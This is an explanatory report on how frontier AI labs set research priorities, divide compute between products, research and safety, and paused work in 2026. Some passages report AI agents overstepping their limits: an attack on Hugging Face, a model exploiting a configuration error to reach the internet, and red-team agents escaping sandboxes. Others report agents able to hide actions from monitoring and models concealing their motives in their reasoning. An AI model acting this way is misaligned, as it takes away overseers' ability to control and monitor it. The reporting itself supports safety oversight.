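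By June 2026, when Latent Space interviewed Chen for *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), OpenAI was concentrating on fewer bets. It has research groups for pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training, which turn a raw model into an assistant that does what people intend. Each group has about three to five bets tied to the main road map, and these get large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute for ideas they believe in. Chen said he and Pachocki were directing compute from the top a little more than before, though a researcher with strong evidence could still change the road map.

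Pachocki explains how he chooses which research to pursue in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited transcript of a spring 2026 podcast interview. He reserves a large part of the compute for methods that keep improving as they get more of it. Many smaller projects could sometimes use the same chips more efficiently, but he thinks a lab that takes on too many projects fails at the most important ones. He asks whether his researchers understand a method, whether it will scale and whether later work can build on it.

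OpenAI started choosing research this way around 2017. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that its projects in robotics, game-playing and language had all improved steadily with more compute. The company therefore sought far more chips than it had planned and concentrated on a few directions, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Being at the frontier depends on how a lab compares with others, so OpenAI's position among its competitors mattered to its strategy years before it sold ChatGPT.

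Judging ideas by whether they scale works against some kinds of research. Pachocki accepts that a language model might not be the most efficient way to forecast the weather, but he prioritizes general reasoning. He has also resisted treating continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as a separate problem. Some researchers left OpenAI to work on it. Pachocki told The Transcript Desk's interview host that he found the excitement about it confusing, because models already learn from the text in their prompts and OpenAI's main research aims to make them better at it. An idea that a chief scientist considers part of the main plan is less likely to get its own budget.

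According to Pachocki, most of OpenAI's research concerned future systems and had become increasingly separate from its short-term product strategy. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI used more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. His "exploration" seems to include experiments that prepare the next commercial model, so a lab could use most of its compute for exploration in this sense and very little for ideas that might never earn money.

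### RLSlow

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best-documented case of a long-term bet that its research leaders pushed through. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training behind these models. He and fellow researcher Szymon Sidor spent that night at the office trying to take in the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

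The project combined two older lines of work, reinforcement learning and pre-training. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview by the venture capital firm a16z, Pachocki and Chen recall that OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning before it had large language models. Its researchers struggled to find a setting in which a system could learn about the real world. Pre-training on huge amounts of text supplied one by giving models a detailed understanding of language. Researchers could then use reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason with what they knew.

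Some people at OpenAI opposed the bet. Pre-training followed by post-training was working well, and Chen told Latent Space that colleagues naturally asked why the company should do anything else. He credits Pachocki, then-chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to start, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the work. Jerry Tworek was another important contributor, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), and worked on a project called Q*, later Strawberry and finally o1. RLSlow may have been an earlier name for the same project or a separate one that fed into it.

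OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a little over a year after the results that Pachocki describes. No rival's product is known to have prompted the work, though it built on shared science, including Google's work on chains of thought. In mid-2023 GPT-4 was still early in its long lead on Epoch AI's index, and no other lab released a reasoning model until after o1-preview.

OpenAI's comfortable lead may have helped RLSlow. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall's model predicts that a tighter race pushes firms towards quick projects, and in 2023 the quick project would have been a better version of the system OpenAI already had. RLSlow also fits Acemoglu's argument that people with unusual beliefs add variety that the market would not pay for. But it is a single case, and Pachocki and Chen tell the story knowing that the project succeeded. Interviewers have much less reason to ask about unpopular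 projects from 2023 that failed.

Rivals did matter by the time OpenAI had a product. Pachocki insisted on hiding o1-preview's full chain of thought from users, after some internal debate. He told The Transcript Desk that his main reason was safety research. If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be polite and harmless. A model might learn to leave out its real motives, and researchers could no longer rely on the reasoning to see what it was trying to do.

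Hiding the reasoning also made o1 harder to copy. Pachocki says he did not think of this at first but that it became a big factor, and in his essay he calls it the secondary reason. OpenAI would probably have had reason to hide the reasoning even if Pachocki had cared only about competition, so the decision is weak evidence of which motive was stronger. It is better evidence that a chief scientist can decide how a product works.

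### From Sutskever to Pachocki

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still chief scientist when RLSlow produced its first results. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he later said he regretted it. Pachocki and Sidor were among the researchers who resigned over the dismissal, and they came back when Altman did. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Altman named Pachocki chief scientist the same day. A month later Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

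OpenAI's change of chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki is a poor test of how much one person's judgement affects a lab's research. Both men had backed work on reasoning, and Pachocki was already leading much of the company's research. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after he took over. The change followed a fight over who should run the company, and there is no sign that a rival's progress caused it.

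Part of Pachocki's next goal also dates from Sutskever's time. In July 2023 Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike set up a team whose stated aim was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at making other AI systems safe. OpenAI disbanded the team after both men left in May 2024. Pachocki now describes automated alignment research as one of the main purposes of a much larger project.

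### The automated AI researcher

Pachocki called an automated researcher a priority in August 2025, when OpenAI led Epoch AI's index. The Decoder reports that he set a goal that autumn for OpenAI to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2026, the company called the project its North Star.

Pachocki distinguishes the intern from the researcher by how long a system can work alone and how precisely people have to describe the job. He told The Transcript Desk that an intern might test a specific idea for improving a model or run an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system in 2026 to succeed if simply told to make models more capable or to solve alignment.

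The project brings together several kinds of research that OpenAI might otherwise treat separately:

- Reasoning has to last longer. In September 2025 Pachocki and Chen put their models' reach at about one to five hours of reasoning, and they wanted to extend it by improving planning and memory.
- Reinforcement learning has to work where nobody can easily check the answer. Even a year-long maths project with a clear final test leaves open what to do on the first day, so a model needs some way to judge partial progress.
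- Coding agents have to use a lab's files, chips and software, since most AI research involves writing code and running experiments.
- Monitoring has to keep up, because people cannot read everything that a system does over several days.

The new goal also displaced mathematics, which had guided OpenAI's work on reasoning because its problems can be extremely hard and still have definite answers. By spring 2026 Pachocki was giving more weight to how useful the next models would be in the real world. In September he wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it more, but was not prioritizing this because automating AI and alignment research was more urgent. Chief scientists rarely name a direction they have passed over. His statement supports The Economist's suggestion that OpenAI's maths papers this autumn were largely a by-product of other work, though it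 does not rule out a separate maths team.

#### Did OpenAI build its research intern?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI claimed that it had built a research "intern", and it offered several kinds of evidence. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Evidence | What OpenAI reported | What it leaves open |
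|---|---|---|
| Running time | Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people in the research organisation worked, as of mid-August | Agents can run in parallel, and some of their work may be useless |
| Spending | The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at customers' prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000 | High spending may reflect cheap access inside the company |
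| Experiments | Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August | OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025 |
| Technical help | Researchers asked for less help in a main support channel | Troubleshooting is only part of research |
| Success | Agents generally succeeded at more tasks between January and July | An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases |
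| Independence | People had to intervene in more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours | Tasks in the definition can last several days |

Some of these figures lost detail when others repeated them. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, but OpenAI wrote that attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not whether agents can replace three researchers for every one on staff.

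Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition allows for human help, so the frequent interventions do not disprove the claim, but they make the intern a modest achievement compared with the researcher OpenAI plans to build. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still decide its research priorities.

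The goal for 2028 has also varied. *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, The Decoder's report on an interview Pachocki gave to MIT Technology Review in March, describes the full researcher as a group of agents that can tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. In September OpenAI described a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. AI research may come first, with other fields to follow, but unless OpenAI settles on a definition, outsiders will find it hard to judge in March 2028 whether it has succeeded.

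#### Rivals' versions

Anthropic measures automation by estimating how much of its AI research Claude leads. Leading a project is harder than spending hours on it. Agents at OpenAI could work three times as many hours as people while people still led every project. Claude could also lead a few projects at Anthropic without doing much of the total work. Comparing the two measures therefore can't show which company has automated more of its research. Both also depend on how a company judges its own staff and systems.

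Google DeepMind is working towards similar abilities in several projects, including its AI co-scientist. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write and test algorithms. Google reported that one of these algorithms shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. Sergey Brin's reported push for self-improving AI would add to this work. Google does not appear to have set a public deadline like OpenAI's.

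Every lab has a reason to want such a system, whatever its rivals do, because faster AI research would help with all its other projects. Competition adds the fear of being the lab without one. Chen told Latent Space that he thinks there is only a small window left for big new ideas from people before models can do research by themselves, a belief that would make someone reluctant to postpone the work.

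### Pachocki's warning about his own goal

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* the same day OpenAI announced its research intern. He expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement and worries that nobody is prepared for it, yet his research road map aims at the systems he is worried about. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes labs will routinely slow down until they agree on shared safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate.

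He offers three reasons for continuing. First, people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend computer systems and protect themselves against other AI agents. He considers this the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. Second, alignment research has tended to advance with AI in general. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made early assistants usable, and reasoning models gave researchers a chain of thought to monitor. Third, he believes OpenAI can remain at the frontier of AI research only by working towards self-improvement.

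His own account weakens the second reason. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that it can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and at solving problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI also says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capability. An automated researcher might help close that gap, but it could widen the gap if it speeds up capability research more than alignment research, since labs can measure capability more easily than good values.

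The third reason concerns competition. Pachocki says that pursuing self-improvement does not mean he considers a great acceleration the right collective choice, especially in the short term. Labs in Gan's model are in the same position. They would accept a common rule but race without one. Pachocki would presumably prefer a slower field with OpenAI still near the front. Nothing in his essay suggests he would give up that place while other labs continued at full speed, although he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary.

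OpenAI has slowed its own work at least briefly. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it also restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so the restriction slowed work on Astra much more than it reduced total training. Pachocki's voluntary slowdowns would face the same problem unless they covered every model in a lab.

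His admission that OpenAI aims at self-improvement to stay at the frontier is better evidence of rivalry than most of what research leaders say about their competitors, because an executive gains little by admitting that the need to keep up helps set his agenda. But the essay is also partly self-interested, since OpenAI would lose less ground by slowing down for safety if the same rules bound its rivals.

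### What leaders say about their rivals

When interviewers ask about a particular competitor, OpenAI's research leaders usually deny that it affects them much. Chen told Core Memory that a lab should not get caught up in competition, because an incremental release might put it ahead for only a few weeks or months, while a new paradigm would matter far more. He said OpenAI was not trying to repeat other labs' results or catch up on benchmarks.

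Core Memory recorded the conversation a couple of days after Google released Gemini 3. It published the episode on 1 December 2025, the day Altman declared a code red and said OpenAI should top a public leaderboard. Chen may still have been right about research, since Fidji Simo later said the code red had not affected the long-term groups, but he was speaking for the part of OpenAI that competition had affected least.

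Recruitment gives Chen another reason to stress independence. He told the same interviewer that Meta had tried to hire about half of his direct reports before it succeeded in hiring anyone from OpenAI. He called OpenAI "a pure AI research company" at its core. That description would appeal to researchers deciding where to work, and might also appeal to the staff he was trying to keep.

Interviews are more useful when leaders reveal a specific change in their researchers' work. Chen said that OpenAI had spent the previous six months strengthening its pre-training, which outsiders could not have learned from its release dates. That push began around May 2025, so Gemini 3 cannot have caused it. The cause could have been Google's brief lead that spring, the rumoured failures of OpenAI's training runs, or a plan that Chen and Pachocki would have followed anyway. Chen did not say how much each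 mattered.

Pachocki's answer about Anthropic is equally hard to interpret. Asked why Claude had done so well with programmers, he said OpenAI had been working on coding products but hadn't made them a main priority. He said the company was now focusing on them because he believed models had become capable enough to change the economy. He also said the quality of current models now determines how fast OpenAI's research moves, because researchers use them so much.

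Better coding models therefore help OpenAI both compete with Claude Code and get closer to an automated researcher. Pachocki could truthfully say he wants them for research, while product managers want them to win back programmers from Anthropic. Outsiders could learn more from projects where research goals and sales conflict, but leaders seldom discuss these, and Chen and Pachocki have not published their spreadsheet.

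### How much power research heads have

A chief scientist's long-term goals affect a lab only if the chief scientist has the authority to assign people and chips to them. At OpenAI, Pachocki and Chen have that authority within research, but Altman decides how much the company spends on research and products. Rivals' products can therefore affect research through Altman's spending decisions, even if Pachocki and Chen ignore those products.

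At Anthropic, the chief executive is also a leading researcher. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and he worked with Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, on the 2020 study of how language models improve with scale. In 2024, Kaplan also took charge of Anthropic's policy on when a model is safe enough to develop or release. If those arrangements still hold, Anthropic's leaders can weigh research, safety and sales without a research chief having to persuade a business-minded executive. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this protects long-term research better or lets commercial concerns influence it sooner.

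OpenAI has separate heads of research and product, whereas Google has now put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of both frontier research and the Gemini app. He is therefore responsible both when the app lacks users and when researchers lack chips. Demis Hassabis can argue for world models or biology in his advisory role, but Kavukcuoglu makes the daily decisions about what Google DeepMind builds.

Mark Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab in July 2025 as part of the company's effort to catch up with rival labs. He said Zhao would set the research agenda while working directly with him and Alexandr Wang. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, so appointing him was also a choice of research direction.

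Meta already had a chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, but Meta spent heavily on them anyway. LeCun kept his title when Zhao arrived, then left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

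## How compute is divided between products, research and safety

Chen and Pachocki rank OpenAI's projects in a private spreadsheet, so outsiders have to infer how labs divide compute from the labs' spending. Until late 2026, they relied on press reports about OpenAI's costs. Then Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Both sets of figures show roughly how much compute goes to customers, but very little about how labs divide the rest.

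### OpenAI's spending

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI elsewhere puts OpenAI's research and development compute for the year at about $5 billion, so it seems to count research compute as roughly $2 billion. Running models for users would then have taken about 26 percent of a $6.8 billion total, or 31 percent of $5.8 billion if research compute was only $1 billion.

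Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training run, excluding trial runs, for each model that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated $400 million, about 8 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. This conclusion relies on leaked, unaudited totals and outside estimates of what the final runs cost, but only a very large error would reverse it.

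Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share of research and development compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. OpenAI spends about ten times as much as either company. Epoch AI explains that a lab at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend money to learn which ones work. Labs that follow can avoid some of that spending. For example, OpenAI's o1 showed other labs that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the money.

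Competition may also have changed how OpenAI used its research compute in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure led OpenAI to pass up a bigger effort that would have taken longer, though this is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI was still on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute that year.

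OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That puts the 2025 budget near $17 billion, and the projected $9 billion for research and development would be just over half of it. The research share may therefore have fallen from about three quarters to just over half in one year, but the drop could be much smaller, since the $9 billion was a forecast and the two figures come from different calculations.

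OpenAI's accounts would show how it divides its compute. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites Financial Times figures of $34 billion in spending and $13 billion in revenue for 2025, without a breakdown by type of research. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in June. The filing stays secret until OpenAI is ready to sell shares, and Altman has since said the offering will not happen in 2026.

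### What counts as foundational research

In early 2026, Mark Chen responded to reports that researchers were leaving OpenAI because it was prioritizing ChatGPT. He said that foundational research still took most of the company's compute. Whether the 2024 figures are consistent with this depends on what "foundational" covers.

| What counts as foundational | Share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 |
|---|---|
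| Everything except serving users | About 74% |
| The same, without GPT-4.5's final training run | About 68% |
| Only the item reported as "research compute" | 17% to 29% |
| Exploratory research with no planned product | Not public |

Chen is right under the first two definitions, but they include much work that few people would call foundational, such as testing whether a new mix of training data improves the next version of ChatGPT. He is very wrong under the third, although some of the $3 billion reported as "training" must also have paid for long-term work.

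Chen was also speaking about a later period. If research and development took only a little over half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, his statement is true only if nearly all of that work counts as foundational. His earlier remark that OpenAI used more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases is easier to accept, because it matches Epoch AI's estimate. A researcher who left because unusual projects were losing chips could also have been right about the loss, since neither Chen's statement nor the spending figures separate those projects from preparation for the next model.

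### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before listing in the United States, on 26 October. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the filing to calculate the following division of the company's compute.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
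| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Revenue, total compute and the cost of serving customers come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimated the last two rows by putting an upper limit on the cost of free access and assigning the remainder to training, research and internal use. That remainder includes safety research and employees' use of Claude, so it does not measure capability research alone. It is larger than the half that Gan assumed for capability research in his model, but the two figures cover different things.

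Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the two periods, and the share of compute that went to research also rose. If customers had been crowding out research, one would expect that share to have fallen. The cost of serving customers also fell sharply relative to what they paid, so Anthropic faced a milder trade-off between customers and research than its revenue growth suggests.

Anthropic still had to give up revenue to develop better models later. It wrote in the filing that customers wanted more than its compute could supply, and that it runs its chips as one pool shared by all kinds of work. Each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in nearly $7. Some chips suit training better than serving, and additional customers might have paid less than the average one, but moving even a tenth of the research compute to customers would probably have raised revenue by billions of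 dollars.

Anthropic ties its research plan to its competitors, although a company without rivals might also have invested heavily in its next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, describes the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this claim is limited evidence on its own. It is consistent, however, with Pachocki's statement that OpenAI needs to pursue self-improvement to stay at the frontier.

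#### Bills that come due whatever happens

Anthropic's contracts for future compute will put more pressure on it to sell. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the contracts described in the filing at $782 billion to $807 billion, and *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a later figure of nearly $900 billion. Several of the largest contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest would cost an average of $103 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October.

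Some compute suppliers also compete with the labs they supply. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, and it is renting Nvidia chips for up to $120.5 billion from SpaceXAI, the combined company that owns xAI. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI deal would cost about $37 billion a year, roughly double Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI could then take back chips that Anthropic uses for research, though it would lose one of its largest customers.

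Anthropic (2026) set its share price at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million new shares, raising about $79 billion before fees. Outside shareholders have little formal power over how it spends the money. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' interests. Investors could still make its next round of chips more expensive to finance by selling their shares.

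### How much goes to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it set up the superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, over four years. People often remember this as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would have been far more. If OpenAI had secured $5 billion of compute by July 2023, to use an invented figure, the promise would have been worth $250 million a year, or half of 1 percent of its 2026 commitments.

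OpenAI apparently did not deliver even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. In those months OpenAI also needed chips to train GPT-4o and serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users. Nobody has shown how much of the shortage came from competition with other labs and how much from OpenAI underestimating demand from its customers.

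After OpenAI disbanded the team, Altman restated the promise in August 2024 as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. His version covers much more compute but also a much wider range of work, which could include content filters and pre-release tests as well as research on controlling systems smarter than people. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check either version.

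No other frontier lab appears to have disclosed what share of its compute goes to safety. Anthropic's filing combines safety research with the rest of its research costs. A precise figure would be hard to calculate because some methods serve both safety and products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and also made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use.

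What a company says about safety spending also depends on its audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, which was addressed to investors. A lab recruiting researchers who worry about AI has an incentive to play up that willingness, so neither kind of statement can replace spending figures.

### Promises that depend on rivals

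Anthropic and OpenAI both take competitors into account in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs before it develops or releases more powerful models. The company used to promise that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

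In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition depends on what the rival does, not on how close it is. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. This wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

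The argument for such conditions is that a careful lab that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one and may lose its influence over the rules. Gan's model partly supports this, since one lab slowing down produces only about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that applies to every lab. The argument against them is that each lab decides for itself whether the condition has been met. If three labs will each stop only with a comfortable lead, none has to stop in a close race, which is when labs in Gan's model take the most risk.

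Anthropic's condition might rarely apply, since none of the company's leads on Epoch AI's index before November 2026 lasted longer than about three months. The word "significant" is also vague, so a lab that wants to continue can always call its lead too small.

OpenAI's condition sets a firmer limit on how far standards can fall, because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival that prompted the change. But a second lab could loosen its rules in response to OpenAI, and a third in response to the second. OpenAI is not known to have used the provision.

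### The pauses of 2026

The labs held back several times in 2026 without waiting for a comfortable lead. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which a company's own AI agents exceeded their limits.

| Lab and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
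| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists better security for its research environments, more chain-of-thought monitoring, and alignment research as the company's response to the Hugging Face attack and the cyber risk from Astra. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, though most of the chips freed by the limits on Astra went to other models.

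The September pause was harder to work around because it covered all of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. In this case, some compute plainly did move from capability research to security work.

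The 11-day pause cost OpenAI less than $1.5 billion in compute, or 3 percent of its commitments for 2026. That figure assumes all its chips were idle, at about $137 million a day, but customers went on using ChatGPT and the pause did not cover less capable models. The lost training time may have mattered more than the money, because a lab can't buy it back.

Anthropic disclosed a similar decision in its IPO filing. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so the filing is better evidence than a company blog post that the delay happened. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up much, because the newspaper doesn't report how long the delay lasted or how the chips were used in the meantime.

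Concern for safety is the obvious explanation for the pauses, but the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, and a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A lab with no competitors would have had the same reasons to stop. Competition probably made the pauses shorter, but OpenAI stopped while Anthropic was level with it or ahead, which shows that a close race doesn't always keep a lab from pausing.

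#### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

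Altman's reply is a rare case of a lab matching a rival's safety measure within days. Competition can evidently spread precautions as well as products, at least when the precautions take few resources. Evaluators take up some staff time and a little compute, whereas a slower pace would reduce a lab's revenue and perhaps end its lead. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. In that respect, the company's position resembles its February policy.

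### Since October

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A company under less pressure to catch up might have waited for that verification before announcing that its defences were ready.

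OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Its successor appeared seven weeks later, so OpenAI gave up one release and about seven weeks, roughly as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Compute spending kept rising through the pauses. On the most likely reading of the Business Times report, Anthropic's compute costs grew by $5 billion in the third quarter. That would bring its compute bill for the quarter to about $10.5 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year, and cut revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to about $1.60. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Much of the new capacity came from contracts Anthropic had signed well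 before its August pause, so even a lab that wants to slow down will have more chips to use, and pay for, each quarter.

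## What published papers show about the range of research

Anthropic's accounts show how much compute goes to research, but not what the research is about. Published papers have titles, abstracts and named authors, so researchers can sort them by topic and measure how widely a company or a whole field spreads its work.

### Measuring breadth

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* splits diversity into variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly papers spread across them) and disparity (how much the topics differ). A field with a hundred topics is still narrow if nearly all its papers deal with one of them, or if the topics barely differ.

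The Rao-Stirling index combines the three in one number:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of papers on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between those topics. The sum covers every pair of different topics. D is therefore the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

Suppose a lab publishes on coding agents, proteins and weather, and any two of these topics are at distance 1. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, multiplying the shares in each pair gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, which add up to 0.17. This version of the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the score is 0.34. Equal shares would give 0.67. If the lab replaced weather with reasoning models, at a distance of 0.2 from coding agents and 1 from proteins, equal shares would give 0.49.

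Leydesdorff objects in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (2018) that the index leaves open how to combine variety with balance, and he measures the three parts separately. For example, two topics of equal size at distance 1 from each other score 0.5, and so do three topics of equal size at distance 0.75.

### Company and university papers before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied the index to AI papers up to August 2020. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so the results describe an earlier period. They started with 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, and picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to identify more than 550 usable topics. They counted two topics as distant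 if the same papers seldom covered both.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) spread to new uses, but stopped rising around 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers from each group, using papers published after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure the researchers tried.

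| | Companies published relatively more on | Universities published relatively more on |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reinforcement learning, recurrent neural networks | Swarm optimisation |
| Applications | Recommendation systems, advertising | Medical scans, patient care, epidemics, self-driving vehicles |
| Other | Software for graphics chips, computer code | Law and ethics |

Companies also did relatively little work on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and logic. Their topics suited businesses with a lot of data and computing power. The gap in health research fits the economic models in which firms choose projects by what they can earn, but it reflects the number of papers, not their value. More than two million researchers have used DeepMind's AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, but a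 topic count gives its paper the same weight as any other.

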